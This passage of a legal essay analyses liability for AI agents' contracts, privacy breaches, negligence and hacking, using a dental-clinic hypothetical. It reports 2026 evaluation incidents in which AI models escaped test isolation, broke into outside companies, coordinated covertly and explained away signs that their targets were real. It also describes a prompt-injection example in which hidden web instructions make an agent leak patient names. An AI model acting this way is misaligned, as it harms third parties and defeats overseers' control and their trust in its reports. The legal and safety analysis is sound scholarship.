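Cheong and colleagues are the most sceptical. They say that trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape an AI agent's conduct, so the law's model of one principal and one legal agent doesn't fit. They would have statutes divide duties among those companies. This is a good argument about who should pay for bad design, and about whether users can trust an AI agent as they would a lawyer or a broker. It is much weaker for contracts with outsiders, because the patient is dealing with his dentist and doesn't need to know how many companies shaped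 the message.

For promises and deals, it rarely matters whether a court calls the AI agent a tool or something like a legal agent. Suppose the clinics' AI agent offered to sell a patient the X-ray machine for $50. The patient could not hold the chain to that offer on either theory. If the court reasons by analogy with agency law, he could not reasonably believe that the AI agent had authority to make the offer. If the AI agent is a tool, the offer is the chain's own, but he ought to know that it is a mistake. He could hold the chain to an ordinary-looking offer on both theories.

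### Does the patient get his free treatment?

The patient has a good case because the text came from the clinic, it was about a real appointment, and businesses often use free offers to attract customers. Courts in common-law countries usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, but the patient's attendance should meet that requirement, since the chain wanted him to attend. Article 8 would probably not protect the chain, because a manager who tells software to reduce missed appointments and lets it message patients could reasonably expect it to offer them an incentive.

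How much he gets is less certain. "Free treatment" most naturally means whatever the appointment was for, so he can have a check-up and a filling if he had booked both. But if he asks for a full set of implants worth thousands, the chain can answer that no reasonable patient would have read the text that way.

The chain could have withdrawn the offer if the manager had noticed it before he set out. If she had noticed it and let him come anyway, her silence would have made his case even stronger. A clear notice in each message that the AI agent cannot offer discounts would also have helped the chain, because it would have made it less reasonable for him to believe that the agent could. After *Moffatt*, a notice on another page of the chain's website probably would not have helped much.

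His case would fail if he had tricked the AI agent, for example by sending it a fake instruction from head office to offer him free care, because he would have known that the chain had not agreed to anything. But if he only read a text and turned up, the chain bears the cost. It could try to recover the money from the supplier, but the price of a filling would hardly justify the legal expense, and Desai and Riedl expect suppliers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms generally do.

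## Does an employer's liability for its staff extend to AI agents?

The rules on authority and contract don't help the patient whose sister received a text about his missed appointments, because nobody promised him anything. If a receptionist had sent the text, the dental chain would very probably be vicariously liable and have to pay him damages, however well it had trained her.

Under current law, an employer's liability for its staff probably doesn't extend to AI agents. This liability, known as vicarious liability, requires somebody to have committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to break. A weaker objection to extending it is that an AI agent chooses its own methods, as an independent contractor does, and hirers are not usually liable for their contractors' wrongs.

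### The two steps of vicarious liability

An employer can be vicariously liable even if it owed the victim no duty. Burrows (2023), writing for the UK Supreme Court in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*, explains that the duty belonged to the person who committed the wrong. English courts first ask whether that person's relationship with the defendant was employment or something similar. They then ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with the person's authorised activities that a court can fairly treat it as part of the job.

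The UK Supreme Court decided *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020) at the first step. The claimants said that a self-employed doctor, Gordon Bates, had sexually assaulted them between 1968 and about 1984, at medical examinations he carried out for the bank. Barclays arranged the examinations and chose the questions it wanted answered. But according to a summary by Deka Chambers (2020), a set of barristers, Bates received no retainer, could refuse an examination and no doubt had his own liability insurance. The Court compared him to a window cleaner or an auditor and held that the bank was not vicariously liable because he was in business on his own account.

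On the same day, the Court used the second step to reject a claim against the supermarket chain Morrisons. An internal auditor had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The Court asked whether his "wrongful disclosure" (quoted in Oxford Law Blogs, 2023) was closely enough connected with the work he had authority to do. The Court held that it was not, because he was pursuing a vendetta against the company rather than doing its business.

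*BXB* (2023) concerned a rape by an elder in a congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses. He earned his living from his own cleaning business, but his relationship with the religious organisation was akin to employment. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, this was because the organisation assigned him work that furthered its aims, it had procedures for appointing and removing elders, and his role fitted into a hierarchy. The claim failed at the second step because he was not doing an elder's work when he attacked the victim and was mainly abusing his position as her close friend. She would have ended the friendship if he had not been an elder, but the Court held that this causal link was not enough.

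American courts also take two steps. They first apply a test that looks mainly at control over the manner and means of the work, then ask whether the employee acted within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement of Agency, conduct is outside that scope if it is independent and "not intended by the employee to serve any purpose of the employer". Lawyers call such conduct a frolic, and they call a minor departure from the job a detour. A delivery driver who stops for a sandwich is on a detour, and his employer is still liable if he hits a cyclist on the way. If he takes the van to the coast for the weekend and hits a cyclist there, he is on a frolic and the cyclist can sue only him.

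### Why freedom over methods seems to reduce liability

Employers have long been liable for methods they did not choose. Burrows quotes John Salmond's 1907 textbook, under which the course of employment includes "a wrongful and unauthorised mode of doing some act authorised by the employer". An employer may be liable even for a method it banned. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company was liable when one of its drivers obstructed a rival bus, although it had told its drivers not to. A receptionist who texted a patient's sister would be in much the same position as that driver, because she was doing her job of getting patients to their appointments, but doing it badly.

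At the first step, however, freedom over methods counts against liability. Suppose the chain had hired a freelance consultant, for a fee, to reduce missed appointments. If she had texted the sister, the chain would generally not be vicariously liable, because she ran her own business and chose her own methods. The AI agent received the same kind of instruction as the consultant.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes this comparison seriously. Where a human sets a goal and an AI agent designs the steps, Yao argues that the relationship resembles independent contracting, so the user should not automatically be liable for the AI agent's methods. One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would make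 his liability depend on whether he had controlled or knowingly approved that step. (Whether the deal bound him is strictly a question of authority, but Yao applies the same reasoning to harm.)

If courts adopted this approach literally, they would reward deployers for supervising less. A clinic that typed three words of instructions instead of three pages would look like a contractor's client rather than an employer. The deployer's liability would also fall as AI agents could do more by themselves, which is when patients would need more protection.

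Yao would move liability to "the developer or deployer who constructed the agent's unconstrained capability space", meaning whoever gave the AI agent its tools without limiting them. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English lawyers, similarly expects that the more a system can do without humans, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does without them. Neither view necessarily excuses the dental chain, because although the supplier built the AI agent, the manager connected it to the patient list, the browser and the messaging account.

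### Is an AI agent really like a contractor?

Yao's comparison depends on the user not controlling the steps. But the American test requires only the *right* to control them, so a hospital can employ a surgeon without directing the operation. The chain could have told the AI agent at any time to leave relatives alone, whereas a client cannot normally change a consultant's methods halfway through a job. A deployer that runs an AI agent and can change its instructions therefore looks more like an employer than a client under this test.

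This reply is weaker if the supplier fixed the settings and hid them, because the deployer's right to control the method may then have little practical effect. The reply also applies very broadly. Anyone who can type an instruction or switch off the software has some right of control, so a patient whose personal AI agent reschedules her appointments would count as its employer. Some people would accept that result, but her situation is very different from the factories and shops for which courts developed the doctrine.

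The English test gives a better reason for rejecting the comparison, because it depends less on methods. According to a commentary by the barrister Webber, the judge Brenda Hale asked in *Barclays* whether the wrongdoer was "carrying on business on his own account" or was in a relationship akin to employment. The clinics' AI agent had no business, since it had no other clients, negotiated no fee and could not turn the chain down for a better offer. It also had most of the features that mattered in *BXB*, because the chain assigned it work that served the chain's own aims, placed it under a manager and could remove it at will. If the AI agent were a person, an English court would have little difficulty grouping it with employees.

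A contractor can also be sued, and she can buy insurance and include the premium in her fee, which makes it fairer to excuse the hirer. An AI agent can't be sued or buy insurance, so treating it as a contractor might leave the patient with nobody to sue. That is a good reason not to apply the contractor exception, but it can't by itself make the chain an employer. Bates's alleged victims lost in the Supreme Court even though he was dead by then. In *BXB* the Court said that a defendant's "deeper pockets" do not justify extending vicarious liability beyond its principles.

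Hirers also keep some duties no matter who does the work. These "non-delegable" duties include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a National Health Service trust using AI diagnostic tools still has the duty to treat patients safely, and so is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that a tool was defective. The trust could try to recover its losses from the developer.

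In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the English Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed a patient a non-delegable duty for treatment by self-employed dentists, although he was not vicariously liable for them. If the chain let an AI agent plan a root canal and the plan was dangerous, the patient could rely on the same duty. The duty helps much less with the texts, because a message about a missed check-up isn't treatment and the sister isn't a patient.

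### Vicarious liability needs somebody else's wrong

Even if an AI agent resembles an employee in every other way, the patient has to show that the agent committed a wrong for which the chain can be held liable. The taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Geoffrey Vos, considered this point in its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for the actions of an AI tool. Vicarious liability arises only from the actions of another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI tool is not a legal person. The statement does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive.

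It also fits Burrows's account in *BXB*. The same difficulty arises in American law. Diamantis (2021) observes in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that liability requires injurious acts and that "only people act".

The rule is slightly looser than Mishcon de Reya's summary suggests, because the victim need not have been able to sue the wrongdoer. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a man carelessly injured his wife, who worked for the same employer. English law at that time did not let her sue him, but the employer still had to pay. So the fact that nobody can sue an AI agent does not by itself rule out the employer's liability. But an AI agent has no duty to anyone, whereas the husband had broken a duty to take care, and only their marriage stopped his wife from enforcing it.

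A court could instead treat the AI agent's *act* as the chain's own and then ask whether the chain had committed a wrong. This works well for contracts, but it doesn't settle negligence claims. Even if the chain counts as having sent the text, the court must still decide whether sending it was careless when software, not a person, made that decision.

### Can software be negligent?

One way to fill the gap is to ask whether the AI agent's conduct would have been a wrong if a human had done it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan thinks this question is fairly easy to answer for deliberate wrongs. If a model hires a hitman, it makes sense to say that it intended the killing. In his view, an AI agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

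Ramakrishnan thinks "artificial negligence" is much harder to identify. Sometimes a model visibly considers a risk and gives it too little weight, which a court could call unreasonable. But a model may also produce a medical diagnosis without any deliberation that a human can follow. In such cases, some scholars would compare the model's error rate with a statistical baseline, such as the error rate of competent doctors.

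The baseline may stop working as models spread. Suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, and it misdiagnoses one patient. Its error rate matches the profession's because the profession is using it, so by that standard it can never be negligent. General-purpose AI agents create a further problem, because there may be no human doing a comparable job. Ramakrishnan imagines an assistant that runs a whole smart home and malfunctions, burning the house down. A court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but he sees no principled way to choose between those with the same architecture, the same computing power or the same job.

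These difficulties matter less for the clinics than for a diagnostic model. Receptionists have been reminding patients about appointments for decades, so a court knows roughly what a competent receptionist would do. It could find that texting a patient's sister was careless without calculating how often receptionists do it, just as it can find that a driver was careless without looking up the average crash rate. Even if every dental chain adopted AI agents that texted relatives, that would not automatically make the texting reasonable. English courts refuse to defer to professional practice that does not withstand logical analysis.

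Another objection is that the software's care may be the wrong thing to examine. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks a model whether a mushroom is edible and becomes ill because the model wrongly answers "yes". If the model made the answer up, it looks negligent. If it found the answer in a database its developer supplied, it may have behaved sensibly, but the developer is no less to blame. Similarly, if the clinic chain's records listed the sister's number as the patient's own, the AI agent could have taken every reasonable care and still texted the wrong person. Under a rule based only on the AI agent's conduct, the chain would not be liable, even though its bad records caused the harm.

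Ramakrishnan sees one significant advantage in vicarious liability. American negligence law rarely compensates people who suffer only distress or financial loss. If a model defrauded a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable, a developer that had carelessly released the model might owe the victim nothing. Vicarious liability for the model's "fraud" would cover the victim's loss, because fraud is a deliberate wrong. It would also help the clinics' patients, since a text to a relative is far more likely to cause embarrassment than physical injury. Ramakrishnan would still prefer courts to widen negligence. Vicarious liability cannot easily reach others who contribute to the harm, such as a careless testing firm, because the model does not act on their behalf.

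### Proposals to treat AI agents like staff

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, would put autonomous machines in a new legal category, "pure legal agents without legal personhood". A machine's conduct could count as a wrong even though the machine was not a person, and whoever deployed it would be liable for the harm it wrongfully caused in the course of its deployment. Huberman proposes this because nobody may be able to trace the harm to a careless designer or user, and negligence law would then leave a blameless victim with the loss.

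This proposal addresses both obstacles. Huberman describes the machines as able to choose their own methods, so that ability cannot turn them into contractors. Huberman also points out that negligence law judges outward conduct by an objective standard, without assessing the defendant's character, which makes it less strange to apply the standard to something that has no character. The article was about machines with bodies, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, but the reasoning extends fairly naturally to software that sends texts. However, courts would have to invent the category, and after *BXB* an English court would probably leave that to Parliament.

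*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes treating some software as a company's employee, which avoids creating a new legal category. A company would be liable for an algorithm as it is for a human employee if it exercises substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. The company must control the algorithm but need not control each method it uses. The chain probably meets this test, because it decided what the AI agent could access, could switch it off and stood to gain from fuller appointment books. The supplier might too, since it controls the underlying software and collects a subscription. This overlap is manageable because English law already allows two employers to be vicariously liable for the same worker.

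In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Tara Brady, a graduate student at New York University, objects to the comparison with staff. She argues that an employee can depart from a company's design, whereas an AI system is an extension of that design, so it makes little sense to speak of a rogue AI system. She would treat AI as part of the company itself. This is persuasive for a bank that trains its own pricing system, but the dental chain bought a product, and nobody there designed it to text relatives. Courts have also often dealt with employees who went too far in pursuing the employer's goal, and the clinics' AI agent resembles them quite closely.

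In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis has since set out criteria that any model of vicarious liability for algorithms should satisfy, including good outcomes for victims and a realistic prospect of adoption, and found that most existing models fail them. Diamantis hopes that these failures will point to a better model.

Yao's proposal differs in sorting each harmful step into one of three types of interaction, rather than giving every AI agent the same status. In "pure tool use", a human controls the software step by step, and ordinary product law applies. "Collaborative planning" covers two cases. If the human sets the goal and the AI agent picks the means, the rules on contractors apply. If the AI agent gives advice and the human acts on it, the rules on professional advice apply. In "autonomous drift", the AI agent replaces the human's goal with another, which Yao compares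 to an employee's frolic.

To classify a step, a court would look in the AI agent's logs for the answers to four questions:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of sub-goals connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the permissions the AI agent had?
- Did the AI agent cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by affecting an outsider, without asking for confirmation?

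The answer to all four questions is probably yes for the text to the sister. The manager set the goal, "ask a relative to help" is a recognisable way to pursue it, the messaging account allowed the text, and the AI agent contacted an outsider without asking anyone. Yao would therefore classify it as collaborative planning and apply the contractor test. The supplier could be liable for not making the AI agent ask first. The chain's liability would depend on whether it had controlled or knowingly approved the method, and perhaps on whether it had given the AI agent too much freedom. Yao takes a similar view of a real case from February 2026, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The operator had reportedly not reviewed the post. In Yao's view, the operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly gave the AI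 agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

A log of the answers to the four questions would be valuable evidence under any theory of liability. But Yao's scheme never makes the deployer liable for the AI agent as an employer is liable for its staff. If the AI agent sticks to the goal but chooses a bad method, Yao treats it like a contractor, and the deployer is not automatically liable. If it abandons the goal, it is on a frolic, and the deployer's liability "detaches entirely". Employees do most of their damage while pursuing their employer's goals by bad methods, and vicarious liability normally covers that damage. Yao's scheme does not, so it comes close to making the deployer liable only for its own fault.

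The frolic comparison is also awkward, because an employee on a frolic is attending to personal business, which an AI agent does not have. Ramakrishnan gives a more plausible example, in which an AI agent shopping for party supplies joins an unrelated conversation and defrauds someone. He thinks it would strain the doctrine to treat this as within the scope of its work. Something similar could happen at the clinics if hidden instructions on a web page made the AI agent send patients' names to a stranger. The AI agent would then be serving the stranger's purposes, and the chain could plausibly argue that this was no longer the chain's business, though it could not argue that about the text to the sister.

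### Who pays for the text to the sister?

Under Huberman's or Diamantis's approach, the chain would very likely have to pay, because the text served the chain's purpose and was an unauthorised way of doing an authorised job. Under Yao's approach, the supplier is the more likely defendant. On the taskforce's view of current English law, the chain is not vicariously liable for anything the AI agent did.

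The patient might not need vicarious liability for this wrong. In England he would probably sue for misuse of private information, which depends on whether he could reasonably expect the information to stay private and whether anything justified disclosing it. The court would not have to decide whether software can be careless. It would still have to treat the text as the chain's own disclosure, but that is fairly easy to accept when the text came from the chain's account. The taskforce takes a comparable approach to defamation, where a company is more likely to count as the publisher if it deliberately deployed the AI to make public statements in the course of its business. American patients would find it harder to sue, because the usual privacy claim requires disclosure to the public or a large group, and this text went only to a sister. Some states, however, allow claims for breach of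 medical confidentiality.

Ordinary vicarious liability can also apply through the clinic manager. The taskforce accepts that an employer may be vicariously liable for an employee's negligent misuse of AI. The manager is an employee, and setting up the agent was part of her job, so both steps are easy to satisfy. The patient would have to show that she was careless in giving the agent the patient list and an unrestricted messaging account, even though she neither chose nor expected a text to his sister.

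## Who is liable for harm when no human chose or foresaw the method?

If the patient sues the dental chain over its manager's carelessness, the manager will reply that she never imagined the AI agent would text the patient's sister. Courts can deal with that reply fairly well under negligence law. Crimes that require intention or knowledge are much harder to apply. Lawyers found this in 2026, when AI models being tested at two companies broke into the systems of organisations outside the tests.

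### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. It left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to see what the models could do without them. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages.

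The AI agents found a way onto the internet anyway. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they left messages for one another and divided up the work, although they were supposed to work separately. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also used accounts on four other services. Much of this was pointless, because most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly assumed the marking system would check how they had found it.

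Anthropic then searched its own records and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. It disclosed a fourth in September. In each test, a Claude model had to find a piece of information hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. Nobody prescribed a method or told the model which systems it could attack. A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, although the instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic believed this too.

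Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. The fourth incident was in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

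In July, Anthropic said its models had mostly believed they were attacking a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and that Mythos 5 still took harmful actions when researchers re-ran the test with clearer evidence. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. A court that wants to know what an AI agent "knew" should be equally careful about relying on the agent's written reasoning.

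### What a negligence claim requires

To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and that this caused a kind of loss the law compensates. The defendant's foresight matters at several of these stages, but it doesn't have to be very detailed.

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes three things a defendant might have foreseen. It draws on meetings of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. A duty of care depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen a risk of harm to the claimant. Damages depend on whether it could have foreseen that *type* of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. It generally does not matter whether the defendant could have foreseen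 the *manner* in which the harm came about.

One authority for this is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that went to the House of Lords. Post Office workmen had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked one of the lamps into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. He won because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a paraffin lamp, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

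The clinic manager is in a similar position to the workmen. She could have foreseen that software with a patient list and an unrestricted messaging account might send private information to the wrong person. It matters little that she would have expected a misdirected appointment reminder sooner than a text to somebody's sister.

But much depends on how a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), workers knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt a minute or two later. The English Court of Appeal refused damages to a man burned in the eruption, although an ordinary splash would have been foreseeable and would have burned him too. A chain's lawyers could use this case to argue that an AI agent tracking down relatives is a different kind of event from a misdirected message. That argument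 would be hard to win, because the patient's complaint is the same in both cases.

Singapore's working group discussed a harder example, in which a company's AI trading agent steals from other people's accounts. Some members thought the company could still be liable, because it could have foreseen financial losses from bad trades. But bad trades would mainly lose the company's or its clients' money, while the theft harms strangers, who would have to show that the company should have foreseen harm to people like them.

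The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement rejects vicarious liability for an AI tool's actions, but the taskforce is fairly confident that negligence can cover such harm. According to Pinsent Masons, it considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The ordinary rule is about whether the type of harm was foreseeable. Because this exception is about the kind of act, it could make the method relevant again.

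Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places the remark in the taskforce's discussion of causation, which helps explain its wording. A knife manufacturer isn't normally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI agent's choice resembles a human decision in some ways, but there may be nobody else to hold liable for it. The taskforce seems to be saying that the agent's choice doesn't break the chain if that kind of choice was foreseeable. For the dental patient, "messaging people it shouldn't" is probably a specific enough kind.

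### What the companies and the clinic manager should have foreseen

A claimant would have an easier case over Anthropic's incidents, because the company lists several precautions that could have prevented them or made them less likely, including checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. A court needs no expertise in AI to see that a hacking exercise should not be connected to other people's computers, so the victims' lawyers would have little need to discuss how inventive Claude had been.

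Because OpenAI had tried to isolate its test, a claimant would have to show that it should have expected the isolation to fail. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites the May paper that introduced ExploitGym, which some OpenAI employees co-wrote. The paper reported that AI agents often looked for weaknesses other than the one they were supposed to use. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 answers, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different weakness. This gave only limited warning of what happened in July, because using the wrong flaw in a piece of test software is very different from attacking another company.

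OpenAI's own report is more damaging. In late May, one of its teams noticed an AI agent using the improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and restarted the tests. It says the leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. That might excuse them personally, but a company can't easily defend itself against a negligence claim by saying one team failed to tell another. Critics asked why OpenAI had not stopped the tests after discovering the message board (Fortune, 2026).

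Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) deals mainly with tools that help people such as doctors and financial advisers make decisions. These tools are useful because they find patterns that people can't see, but this also means a doctor may have no way of telling which answers are wrong. This is the basis for the claim, which Reed and colleagues adopt, that nobody can foresee the errors of a system that nobody can explain.

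Selbst's argument is strong for AI that gives advice but weaker for AI agents that act. A doctor who can't tell whether an AI's diagnosis is good has few ways to protect the patient. But a deployer can take the same precaution as under the GDPR and limit what an AI agent can reach. This doesn't require foreseeing the agent's method, just as a farmer can fence in a bull without knowing what will provoke it.

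Opacity also makes it harder for a court to decide which precautions were reasonable. The manager could have made the AI agent perfectly safe by giving it no patient list, browser or messaging account, but then it would have been useless. If she knew only that it might do something odd, she had little idea which restrictions were worth the loss of usefulness. The Singapore group also found it hard to define a reasonable level of safeguards. It suggested judging ordinary consumers by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". A business that holds health records should expect a court to hold it to a higher standard.

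Some members of the group argued that unpredictability supports liability, because everybody knows that AI agents do unexpected things, so anyone who develops or uses one has foreseen the unexpected and accepted the risk. This argument goes too far. If a general awareness that something might go wrong were enough, every harm would be foreseeable and the test would exclude nothing. The group recognised that foreseeability would remain a problem unless somebody could define the type of harm.

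A better argument is that particular kinds of misconduct become foreseeable once they have happened. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report, the law professor Ryan Calo says that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but later defendants could not. OpenAI may soon be one of those later defendants. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the company has since admitted to other incidents, in which its AI agents took over a German wiki to exchange messages and broke into an Australian government health portal.

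The common law used to hold an owner liable for a dog bite only if he knew the dog was inclined to bite, so the first victim often got nothing. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to classify AI systems along the lines of medieval animal law. Safe and dangerous dogs have owners who answer for them, whereas wolves have none. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but the comparison doesn't fit very well because everyone knows whose AI agents were involved.

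The manager's position is in some ways worse than OpenAI's, because OpenAI tried to keep its AI agents off the internet and she connected hers to it. A closer comparison is a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In the manager's favour, she had asked for fuller appointment books, while the institute was running a hacking test. A court would still probably find her careless for leaving the messaging account unrestricted, since limiting it to patients' own numbers would have cost the chain almost nothing.

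### Would a precaution have made any difference?

Even a careless defendant isn't liable if the same harm would have happened anyway. This is a difficulty with AI agents, because they don't always follow instructions. In a hypothetical from Singapore's paper, Alice tells her AI agent to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything sensitive. Her details are in an online document, but the service that hosts it is down, so the agent hacks the service and accidentally exposes other people's documents. Its written reasoning shows that it would have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class was filling up. If someone accused Alice of giving inadequate instructions, she could answer that better ones would have made no difference.

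Courts normally have to guess what would have happened otherwise, because they can't replay an accident with one detail changed. A developer can re-run a model this way from a chosen point, as Anthropic did for its September assessment. When researchers gave Opus 4.7 more clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5. Better instructions might therefore have prevented Opus 4.7's attack but not Mythos 5's, although Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all the attacks.

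Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant would have good evidence if a precaution stopped the harm in most re-runs. But the developer has the model and the records, so a dental patient would need a court order and an expert to pursue a claim that might be worth a few thousand pounds. Weinstock also warns that one AI agent may distribute a task among thousands of others, making it hard for any human to reconstruct who or what decided anything.

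The Singapore group accepted that everyone in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care. She had told the AI agent to ask first, the company that sold it had warned her that it might act unexpectedly, and the hosting service had industry-standard security. The group also thought that hacking might be too far from a personal assistant's everyday tasks for the losses to be foreseeable. Three months later, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported that an Australian's AI agent had allegedly hacked a booking system and removed somebody from a full fitness class to make room for him.

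Victims cannot recover damages in negligence if everyone was careful. The UK taskforce thinks English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a special regime, but it accepts, in a passage quoted by Freshfields, that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", apart from the relatively narrow cases that product liability covers. Most of the Singapore group also thought the common law could handle many cases, though they worried more about the cost to claimants of proving their case. Neither group regards the remaining gap as an oversight. Negligence law has always left some accidents uncompensated, and the case for changing that depends on how many such accidents AI agents cause.

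### Why hacking law is harder to apply

Neither paper deals with crime. The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon also relied on against Perplexity. Its central offence is accessing a computer *intentionally* and without authorisation. *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish of the law firm Ballard Spahr, notes that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system commits the intrusion.

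They suggest using a provision about recklessness. A company that runs a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world might be consciously disregarding a known risk. But the provision, as they quote it, covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any access to Hugging Face.

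Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. He hadn't directed its spread, and prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended the damage. But he had designed the program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had told its AI agents to attack test software in an environment it thought was closed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking with AI, but an executive order can't remove the need to prove intent.

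Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because a company would have to be at least reckless. He describes this as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway, though recklessness usually requires less than that. An article on Mondaq also quotes the rule that corporate criminal liability normally depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees". British law may have a similar gap. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK's 1990 computer misuse statute may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of hacking.

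Suppose the clinics' AI agent had guessed a patient's password to read her private posts. A receptionist who did that would very likely have committed a crime. But the manager didn't intend or know about what the agent did, and software can't be a defendant. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, "and yet no ..." (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) predicted the same kind of conduct and argued for designing AI agents to obey the law, at least where the stakes are high.

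Weil's warning is right about many crimes but only partly right about damages, because the patient could still sue the chain for its own carelessness. In America, that claim might fail if she suffered only distress or financial loss, which is one reason hacking statutes matter to victims as well as prosecutors. The federal Act lets people sue for losses caused by a violation, but they must first prove the violation, including intent.

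In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards instead of looking for intentions they don't have. A court could ask whether the program's conduct met a standard of reasonable care, or presume that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the software would be responsible for that conduct. This would work well for damages claims, where negligence already uses an objective standard. It is much less suitable for serious crimes, because it could mean imprisoning someone for an intention that neither she nor the software had.

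Daniel Gervais and John Nay's idea of functional intent is closer to Ramakrishnan's view of deliberate wrongs, and would let a court find intent in how a system pursues a goal. There was plenty of such evidence at OpenAI, where one AI agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. A jury would probably convict a human who left a similar note. Another advantage of an approach based on conduct is that a court needn't assume that the AI agent's written reasoning is accurate.

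Even if a court finds that the software had intent, it must still decide whom to punish. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares judging an AI agent as if it were a legal person to calling a king's act unlawful even though nobody can prosecute him. Judging the agent this way is a sensible way to describe what went wrong at Hugging Face, but a court would need a rule that attributes the agent's intent to the company, and vicarious liability probably isn't available for software.

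### The lawsuits against OpenAI

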